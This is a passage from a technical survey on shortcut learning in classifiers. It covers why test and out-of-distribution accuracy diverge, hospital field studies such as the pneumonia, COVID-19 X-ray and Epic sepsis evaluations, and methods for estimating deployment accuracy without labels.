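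They also prove, for linear regression, that using an extra shortcut can reduce the loss on test data and increase it on OOD data, much as the two shortcuts in the earlier worked example raised test accuracy but lowered accuracy once they stopped predicting the label. (The formula printed in the main text refits the regression to the OOD data, in which case an extra feature could never increase the loss. The claim makes sense for weights learned from the training data.)

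### Noisy labels

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 image networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label. They corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and compared three cases:

- With correct labels that the networks fitted completely, test and OOD accuracy rose together.
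- With noisy labels that the networks fitted completely, OOD accuracy fell as test accuracy rose.
- With noisy labels that the networks did not fit completely, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower network, the two rose together again, but less closely.

Coloured digits gave a similar result, with a positive correlation at low label noise and a negative one at high label noise. In these experiments, a shortcut without label noise did not make the correlation negative. On Waterbirds, however, Teney and colleagues found a trade-off without adding any noise. The difference may come from the shifts, since Waterbirds' test data contain many images whose background points to the wrong label.

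Sanyal and colleagues explain their result with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. To fit a mislabeled example, a network has to use something that sets it apart, and nuisance features can do this. A strong shortcut can make the problem worse, because the network then treats the core features much like nuisance features.

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting errors for a linear classifier. Suppose it uses *n* nuisance features, each with a weight between τ and *M* in size. The shift moves these features independently, with a random variation of σ, and on average pushes the score down by at least γ per unit of weight. If *C* is the largest score for any input that the classifier labels positive, and *C* is at most *n*τγ, then the shift changes a positive answer with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

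Γ = *n*(τγ − *C*/*n*)² / (2σ²*M*²).

The average pushes add up in proportion to *n*, while the random variations grow only with its square root because they partly cancel. For example, if every weight has size 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and *C* = 2, the shift changes at least 22% of positive answers with 50 nuisance features and at least 99% with 100.

In their simulations, more training data raised test accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, so the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. The theorem covers only the OOD errors, so the evidence that test accuracy rises at the same time comes from the experiments. Corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is also extreme, and milder noise had a weaker effect on the digits.

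The theorem is consistent with Miller and colleagues' model because the two concern different shifts. Miller and colleagues' shift points in a random direction, which is unlikely to oppose the classifier's weights strongly, whereas Sanyal and colleagues assume a shift that does oppose them.

### Benchmarks in which the shortcut still works

A strong positive correlation between test and OOD accuracy may also reflect the OOD data more than the models. On popular benchmarks for avoiding shortcuts, standard training often achieves the best OOD accuracy, even though shortcuts should reduce it. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these benchmarks don't contain a shift that makes the shortcuts harmful. They derive conditions under which a benchmark can reliably measure reliance on shortcuts.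 They show that test and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions, but on most leading benchmarks they do.

The workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) gives one such condition. The shortcut's correlation with the label must reverse in the OOD data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

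The earlier worked example shows how weak the shortcuts must be. Its classifier combines a core feature that is right 90% of the time with two independent shortcuts that are each right 80% of the time. We can compare it with a classifier that uses only the core feature.

| Each shortcut is right | Core feature and shortcuts | Core feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (test data) | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| 78% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
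| 75% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 60% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 20% | 32.8% | 90.0% |

On a benchmark where the shortcuts are right 78% of the time, the classifier with higher test accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy. The benchmark contains a real distribution shift, but relying on the shortcuts still improves accuracy on it. The classifier with higher test accuracy has lower OOD accuracy only when the shortcuts are right less than 75% of the time.

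Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* illustrates the problem using photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. New photographs from another country would be out-of-distribution (OOD) data, but if the cows there also stood on grass, the test wouldn't show whether a classifier relied on the background.

A strong rising line suggests that a benchmark is a poor test of methods for removing shortcuts, but a benchmark without a line isn't necessarily a good test. For example, noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 without any planted shortcut. A rising line is also useful to a developer whose deployment data resemble the benchmark, because the shortcuts will probably keep working there.

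### Inverse subsets inside ordinary benchmarks

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, propose a different explanation for the line. An OOD dataset may contain many examples on which better models do worse, but averaging them with the rest hides the pattern. Their method, OODSelect, searches for those examples in five steps:

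1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the training source and measure their test accuracy.
2. Record whether each model is right or wrong on every OOD example.
3. Choose how many OOD examples to select.
4. Search for a subset of that size on which the correlation between test accuracy and subset accuracy is as low as possible. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen size.
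5. Measure the correlation on models that the search did not use. The researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final measurement.

In Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs, the models trained on images from three camera locations, and the OOD images came from a fourth. The correlation across models between test accuracy and OOD accuracy was 0.89 on all 6,122 OOD images, but −0.77 on 1,000 selected from them. The selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the images left out included centred bobcats in daylight.

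The largest subset, as a share of its dataset, was 55,000 of 71,433 chest X-rays, or 77%. The models learned to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality from four collections and were tested on a fifth, from a single institution. The correlation was 0.86 across all the images and −0.60 on the subset.

For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column is the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

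| OOD data | All examples | Correlation on all | Subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
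| VLCS (photographs from several datasets) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The paper gives two values for the 55,000 X-rays, −0.60 in a plot and −0.46 in its full results table. The negative sign isn't in much doubt, because the table also gives −0.83 for 50,000 images, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

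Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't explain their findings. The rank correlations support this for the X-rays and comments, but not for every dataset. For PACS and for hospital 5 in Camelyon17, the rank correlation is positive, so the negative correlation depends on how far apart some models are. For Terra Incognita, the correlation is −0.77, but the rank correlation is only −0.22. PACS in particular offers little evidence of an inverse pattern, because its subset is only 6% of the images.

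### Could the search alone explain the result?

OODSelect looks for negative correlations, and with thousands of examples to choose from, it is likely to find one even by chance. Testing on held-out models partly answers this objection, because a subset that merely fitted random errors of the models in the search should not produce the same correlation in other models.

Many of the models were similar, however, and similar models, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, may make the same mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the test using one family of architectures to select the images and another to measure the correlation, for example ResNets and then vision transformers. This changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusion. The example they show is the X-ray data, where the inverse pattern was already strongest.

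They also compared the selected subsets with random subsets of the same size and with the examples that models misclassified most often.

| OOD data and subset size | Selected | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 5,000 | −0.98 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| Chest X-rays, 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CivilComments, 25,000 | −0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita, 1,000 | −0.77 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
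| VLCS, 800 | −0.33 | 0.94 | −0.23 |

Random subsets have nearly the same correlation as the full dataset, so using fewer examples doesn't reverse the correlation. For the X-rays and comments, the correlation on the most often misclassified examples is also very different from the correlation on the selected ones, so difficulty isn't the main explanation. In VLCS these two correlations are close, and difficulty may explain much of the result.

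Wrong labels in the OOD data are another possible cause. If an image of a healthy chest were labeled "abnormal", a better model would be more likely to be marked wrong. If such labels caused the pattern, better vision-language models should also do worse on the selected examples. But when the researchers tested vision-language models on those examples without further training, the correlation was positive in every image dataset, from 0.62 in VLCS to 1.00 in Camelyon17. This is only moderate evidence against this explanation, because the models may have seen the datasets during training.

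The experiment also held out only models, not images. It therefore shows that the selected X-rays produce an inverse correlation in new models, but not that anyone could recognise such X-rays among new patients. The researchers found modest differences between the selected images and the full set. A category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) appeared in 68% of the selected images and 61% of all images. Automatically generated descriptions of the subsets gave inconsistent results. The subsets are therefore good evidence that better models fail on particular examples, but weaker evidence about which shortcuts cause the failures.

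A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls. Suppose a better model loses 1 point on 77% of the X-rays and gains 10 points on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, so the overall trend looks good even though the model got worse on most of the images. The correlation would be the same if the loss were only 0.1 points.

### Choosing among the best models

A strong correlation over a wide range of accuracies is compatible with a poor ranking of the best models. Suppose two thirds of the models in a comparison have test accuracies between 76% and 96%, and the line has an R² of 0.95. If we pick two models at random, the one with higher test accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy about 93% of the time. Now suppose a developer considers only the best models, two thirds of which are between 94.5% and 95.5%. The scatter around the line is the same, but the differences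 in test accuracy are much smaller. The correlation among these models is about 0.40, and test accuracy picks the better of two only 63% of the time. Even if R² were 0.99 in the whole comparison, the figure would be 75%. (These calculations assume bell-shaped variation on the probit scale.)

This is enough to explain a wide spread among the best models, but not a reversed order. A plausible cause of the reversal is that weak models improve mainly by learning the task, which helps on both sources, while strong models have less left to learn from the core feature and gain their last few points of test accuracy from shortcuts or fitting noise. The rise and fall in OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 fits this explanation. A comparison across a wide range of models can then show a rising line even though the order reverses among the best models.

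*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found a similar pattern in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a related task where the aim is to recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than classify them. Across 56 models, detection improved with test accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined. A single correlation over all the models did not show this rise and fall. Most of the models less accurate than the ResNet-50 had been trained adversarially, which lowers test accuracy, so differences between training methods may explain part of the pattern.

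Testing the best models on one OOD dataset helps only if the result carries over to others. Scores on two OOD datasets may correlate simply because both rise with test accuracy, so *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) proposes removing the effect of test accuracy before measuring the correlation. Suppose model A beats model B on one OOD dataset by more than their test accuracies predict. A positive remaining correlation suggests that A will also do better than predicted on the other dataset. If the remaining correlation is near zero, A's advantage on the first dataset is little reason to prefer it for the second.

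## Field evidence: classifiers in hospitals and other real settings

In a field study, researchers take a classifier with a known test result and measure its performance somewhere new, such as another hospital or a ward where staff already use it. These studies come closest to measuring deployment accuracy, but they are harder to interpret than experiments with planted shortcuts. Hospitals may differ in their patients, equipment and definition of a disease, and any of these differences can lower a score even if the classifier uses no shortcut.

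### How accuracy can fall without a shortcut

Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of other patients that it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%:

- at 50% prevalence, its accuracy is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%;
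- at 10% prevalence, its accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 70% = 72%.

Accuracy falls by 8 points even though the classifier flags the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy patients as before. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who are ill, falls from 75% to 25%.

Many medical studies therefore report the AUC, which compares the scores of pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without (0.5 is chance). A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect it, but other differences between hospitals can:

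- the case mix may be harder, for instance because the disease is milder or other patients have similar symptoms;
- the hospitals may use different definitions of who has the disease;
- a different scanner may make the signs of disease less visible.

Equipment can also become a shortcut when disease prevalence differs between machines. If a hospital uses one scanner mainly for its sickest patients, a classifier can learn to recognise the scanner. A drop in AUC at a new hospital is only a first sign of a shortcut, and researchers need further tests to confirm it.

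### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of Indiana hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both.

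| Training data | AUC on held-out data from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | Mount Sinai 0.695, Indiana 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | NIH 0.717, Indiana 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Indiana 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The exceptions were the two single-source classifiers in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia, so the study could easily have missed a real drop.

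The classifier trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test data, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. The combined AUC is higher because it also includes comparisons between patients from different hospitals. In nearly three quarters of all comparisons, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the patient without it is from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861.

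The accuracy figures differ even more. With thresholds set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, this classifier was 73.2% accurate on the combined test data and 23.8% accurate in Indiana. Prevalence explains little of this drop, since specificity also fell, from 70.6% to 23.0%. The Indiana figure is imprecise because the threshold there depends on one or two patients.

To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals. Overall prevalence was 5% in every dataset, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

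| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Test AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on its test data. Unequal rates raised the test AUC by up to 16 points, which is strong evidence that the classifiers used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence that the shortcut made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals for the Indiana results overlap. In the first experiment, the classifier trained on both sources had the largest drop but also the highest AUC in Indiana. A large drop can therefore come from an inflated test result rather than from unusually poor performance elsewhere.

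The images contained many cues to the hospital they came from. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would therefore leave many other cues, much as removing one of the eight planted shortcuts from the cat and dog photographs would leave seven.

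A classifier can learn such shortcuts even if developers train and use it in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors on 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images.

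Other differences could explain part of the drop between hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia as present when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. These differences can't explain the rise in test AUC in the five-dataset experiment, because the images came from the same two hospitals each time.

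Zech and colleagues didn't measure how much each cue contributed to the pneumonia predictions. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) tested one cue, the direction the X-ray beam passed through the patient. A classifier trained to ignore beam direction did better on data from another hospital than one trained in the standard way, which suggests the standard classifier had been using it as a shortcut.

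### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported very accurate classifiers for detecting the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any difference between the sources could predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this design with two datasets. One combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 older NIH images. The other combined 1,596 COVID-19 images with 96,270 others, all from one region of Spain.

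DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs above 0.99 on held-out images from whichever dataset they used for training, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. The advantage over guessing roughly halved, which an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) wrongly describes as accuracy falling by half. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data because the images came from a single region, but the drop was large whichever dataset they trained on.

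They also tested whether network size or different label definitions explained the gap. Simpler models had the same problem, so network size was not the cause. Images in scientific publications probably show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in patients whose lungs look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

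To find the shortcuts, they used three methods:

1. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the answer, often highlighted left and right markers, arrows and image edges.
2. A generative network learned to make COVID-19 images look like the others and vice versa. It changed the lungs, which contain real evidence of the disease, but also the markers, annotations and image borders.
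3. The researchers edited individual images and measured the change in the classifier's output.

The edits are the most direct evidence. In one pair of images, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers. The log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in the negative image (a probability of about one in a million to 50%) and fell from 10.00 to 4.37 in the positive image, where the probability stayed above 98%. At most 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appeared in COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds by about 6.5. The classifier therefore used several shortcuts. The simple theory predicts equal and opposite changes when two markers are swapped, so the shortcuts' weights didn't add up exactly as it describes.

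Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can also be shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Cropping out the markers and annotations would not remove these shortcuts.

Some shortcuts may also work at the new hospital, so a good result there doesn't prove that a classifier relies on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient position differed in similar ways in both datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the classifiers' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining AUC came from shortcuts.

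Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A classifier that recognises the tube could do well at every hospital that tests it on past X-rays, yet miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who haven't been treated.

The COVID-19 study measured performance on out-of-distribution data rather than in clinical use. According to the Allen School, DeGrave thought clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

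### A sepsis model that missed its advertised result

Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that damages organs. Its developer, Epic, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

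The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, but an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports a sensitivity of 33%, which means the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases.

Much of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The evaluators used a definition closer to that of US health agencies. They also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, when an alert would come too late to be useful. Karandeep Singh, one of the evaluators, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

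A shortcut may also have contributed, because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. These orders predict sepsis well, but usually because a doctor already suspects an infection. Excluding late scores removes much of this cue's benefit. The published figures don't show how much of the gap came from the shortcut, the definition of sepsis or differences between patients, so this case is much weaker evidence of shortcut learning than the X-ray studies.

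Results for the same model also varied widely between evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version in use across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The table gives results with the alert threshold set separately for each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

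| Health system | AUC | Sepsis rate | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 38.9% | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 44.2% | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 71.5% | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 60.3% | 96% | 20% |

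This time the developer's figures proved accurate. The new version also did better than the original at all four systems, where the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon because sepsis was less common among its patients. At Oregon's prevalence, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct instead of a fifth. Case mix may explain some of the differences in AUC. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before a patient enters hospital, and the two systems with the highest AUCs had more cases that began in the emergency department. Those two systems were also the ones that included community or safety-net hospitals, and four results are too few to separate the effect of case mix from that of hospital type.

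A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. On the model's 100-point scale, the threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

All four systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients before using it, so the good results don't show that one fixed model works everywhere. The evaluation is closer to a test on later data from the training source than to a test at a new hospital. The label definitions also matched better this time. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained the second version to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 criteria, which the evaluators also used. Since the type of model, the labels and the local training all changed between versions, the comparison can't show which change helped most.

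There is some evidence that the new version relies less on doctors' existing suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by just 1 to 3 points, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

How evaluators count predictions had a larger effect. The AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers evaluated every score as a prediction of sepsis later in the same stay, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. At Emory, the difference was 14 points, with the same model and patients. An evaluator who compared a per-visit AUC with a per-score AUC could mistake this difference for a failure in deployment.

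Two other features of the study could make the model look better than it is. The study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour if they had no blood count, because the developer considers the scores unreliable at that point. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30.1% of visits with sepsis. An alert may also prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could influence the labels used to judge it. Wong and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely because sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version, and the original version had already been producing alerts.

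### Shortcuts in medical multimodal models

Vision-language models, also called multimodal models, can answer medical questions without special training for each task. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) looks for shortcuts in how OpenFlamingo, a family of small, openly available models, judges whether a skin lesion is malignant.

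Their method tests thousands of visual concepts, such as "tattoo" or "hair". For each one, it finds the corresponding direction in the model's internal activations, then calculates how a small change in that direction affects the probability of the answer "malignant". The researchers checked the method on artificial images in which a shortcut's link to the label reversed between the training data and the audit images. It correctly identified whether the shortcut made an answer more or less likely in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the contents of the images with the model's answers.

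Doctors' blue or purple ink marks were one important cue in the skin images, a shortcut that D'Amour and colleagues also described. Janizek and colleagues confirmed this by adding ink marks to generated images of skin, which raised the predicted probability of malignancy. The ink affected predictions for both light and dark skin when the prompt contained no examples, but only for dark skin when it did. A hospital that checked the model with one prompt could therefore miss a shortcut that appears with another.

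The models also relied on the part of the body. One gave lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face, neck or scalp than when it was plain skin. Some of this reliance could be legitimate, since the risk of skin cancer may depend on the site. In a separate test on chest X-rays, one of the most important concepts for telling normal from abnormal images matched pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor was already treating or monitoring the patient.

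The audit can miss some shortcuts. In the artificial images, it failed to detect reliance on whether an object was at the top or bottom, or on the left or right, so it might also miss a cue such as the shoulder position in the COVID-19 images. The study shows that these models use several shortcuts, but it doesn't compare their accuracy at different hospitals, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose in deployment.

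### Which classifiers get measured

These cases are not a random sample of classifiers in use. The COVID-19 researchers chose a design they suspected would encourage shortcuts. Researchers may also find it easier to publish a surprising failure than a result that confirms the developer's figures. Developers, by contrast, have an incentive to publicise good results. We therefore can't use the proportion of failures in published studies to estimate how often classifiers fail in practice.

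Most deployments have no published results. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using the second version of its sepsis model, and that more than 100 were still using the first. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, and note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without checking their performance locally. Hospitals with the staff to evaluate a model may also be better at adjusting it to their patients, in which case published results would be better than typical ones.

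Even where a hospital does check, a good average can hide failures, as in the chest X-ray subsets that OODSelect found.

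## Estimating deployment accuracy without labels

A hospital that installs a classifier receives new inputs every day, but the correct labels may come much later or not at all, because an expert has to reread the X-ray or review the patient's record. Researchers have developed methods that estimate deployment accuracy from the classifier, its labelled test data and unlabelled inputs from deployment. The unlabelled inputs show how often each kind of case now occurs, but not whether a cue still goes with the same label, so every method has to make an assumption about that.

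### Average confidence

The simplest method estimates accuracy as the classifier's average confidence on the deployment inputs, where confidence is the probability the classifier gives to the label it predicts. This assumes that the classifier is calibrated in deployment, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the inputs where its confidence is 90%.

Developers often improve calibration by temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They choose the constant that best fits the labelled test data. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that this made accuracy estimates much better. On artificially distorted ImageNet photographs, the average error fell from 24.6 to 8.5 percentage points. But they note that networks calibrated on one source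 are seldom calibrated on another.

### A confidence threshold

Garg and colleagues propose a different method, average thresholded confidence (ATC):

1. Calculate the classifier's confidence on each labelled test input.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of test inputs below it equals the test error.
3. Use the share of deployment inputs above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

The individual probabilities can be wrong, because the method only assumes that the number of deployment inputs below the threshold still matches the number of errors on them.

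Garg and colleagues prove that this can hold even when a shortcut fails, in a model where the core feature always points to the right label. The earlier film-review classifier, with a weight of 0.4 on the core feature and 0.8 on punctuation, shows why. Suppose core values range evenly from 0 to 10. The classifier errs only on reviews in the flip group with core values below 2, which are 20% of the group. The threshold is a margin of 0.4 in either direction. The only reviews below it are those in the flip group with core values between 1 and 3, also 20% of the group. ATC misses the errors below 1 and counts correct answers between 2 and 3 as errors. These two mistakes cancel however large the flip group is, so the estimate stays exact as punctuation becomes less reliable.

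The estimate can be too high if the core evidence also weakens. If core values in deployment range only from 0 to 2.5, the classifier is wrong on 80% of the flip group, but only 60% of it falls below the threshold. With half the reviews in the flip group, accuracy is 60% and the estimate is 70%.

### Agreement between models

Two models agree on an input when they give the same answer, which anyone can check without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between neural networks often follows the same line as accuracy. Their method extends the "accuracy on the line" results of Miller and colleagues:

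1. Collect several networks and measure their test accuracy.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on the test inputs and on the deployment inputs.
3. Convert these figures to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, apply its slope and intercept to each network's test accuracy.

On CIFAR-10.1, a re-creation of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network with 95% test accuracy, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

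The method assumes that the two lines match. Baek and colleagues observed this for neural networks but not for other models, such as logistic regression and random forests. Developers can at least check without labels whether agreement follows a straight line. The next table gives R² for that line and each method's average error in percentage points. The agreement method's figures come from a refined version of it that also uses each network's own agreement with the others.

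| Deployment data | R² of agreement line | Average confidence | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.997 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.995 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 0.226 | 13.3 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 0.424 | 4.5 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

The check correctly flagged the two datasets where the agreement method did worse. But it rests on an observed regularity rather than a theorem, and networks that share a shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer.

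### The two-shortcut classifier

The earlier worked example shows how these estimates can fail. It has a core feature that is right 90% of the time and two shortcuts that are each right 80% of the time. Its classifier has only three levels of confidence, depending on which cues agree. The table gives the share of inputs at each level, followed by the classifier's accuracy on them.

| Cues that agree | Confidence | Test data | Both shortcuts random | Both shortcuts reversed |
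|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.3% | 58%; 99.3% right | 25%; 90% right | 10%; 36% right |
| Core feature and one shortcut | 90% | 32%; 90% right | 50%; 90% right | 32%; 90% right |
| The shortcuts, against the core feature | 64% | 10%; 64% right | 25%; 10% right | 58%; 0.7% right |

On the test data, confidence equals accuracy at every level, so calibration is perfect and temperature scaling would change nothing. When both shortcuts become random, average confidence is

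0.25 × 99.3% + 0.50 × 90% + 0.25 × 64% = 85.8%,

while accuracy is 70.0%. The average falls because the cues now disagree more often, but it doesn't fall far enough, because the top and bottom levels now overstate the classifier's accuracy.

ATC can't match the 7.2% test error exactly with only three levels. The closest match is a threshold between 64% and 90%, which counts 10% of test inputs as errors.

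| Deployment | Accuracy | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test data | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| One shortcut random | 85.0% | 90.1% | 87.0% |
| Both random | 70.0% | 85.8% | 75.0% |
| Both reversed | 32.8% | 75.9% | 42.0% |
| Both fail on the same 20% of inputs | 80.0% | 90.1% | 74.0% |

Whenever the shortcuts change, ATC estimates deployment accuracy more closely than average confidence does, but its estimate can be too high or too low, so a developer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

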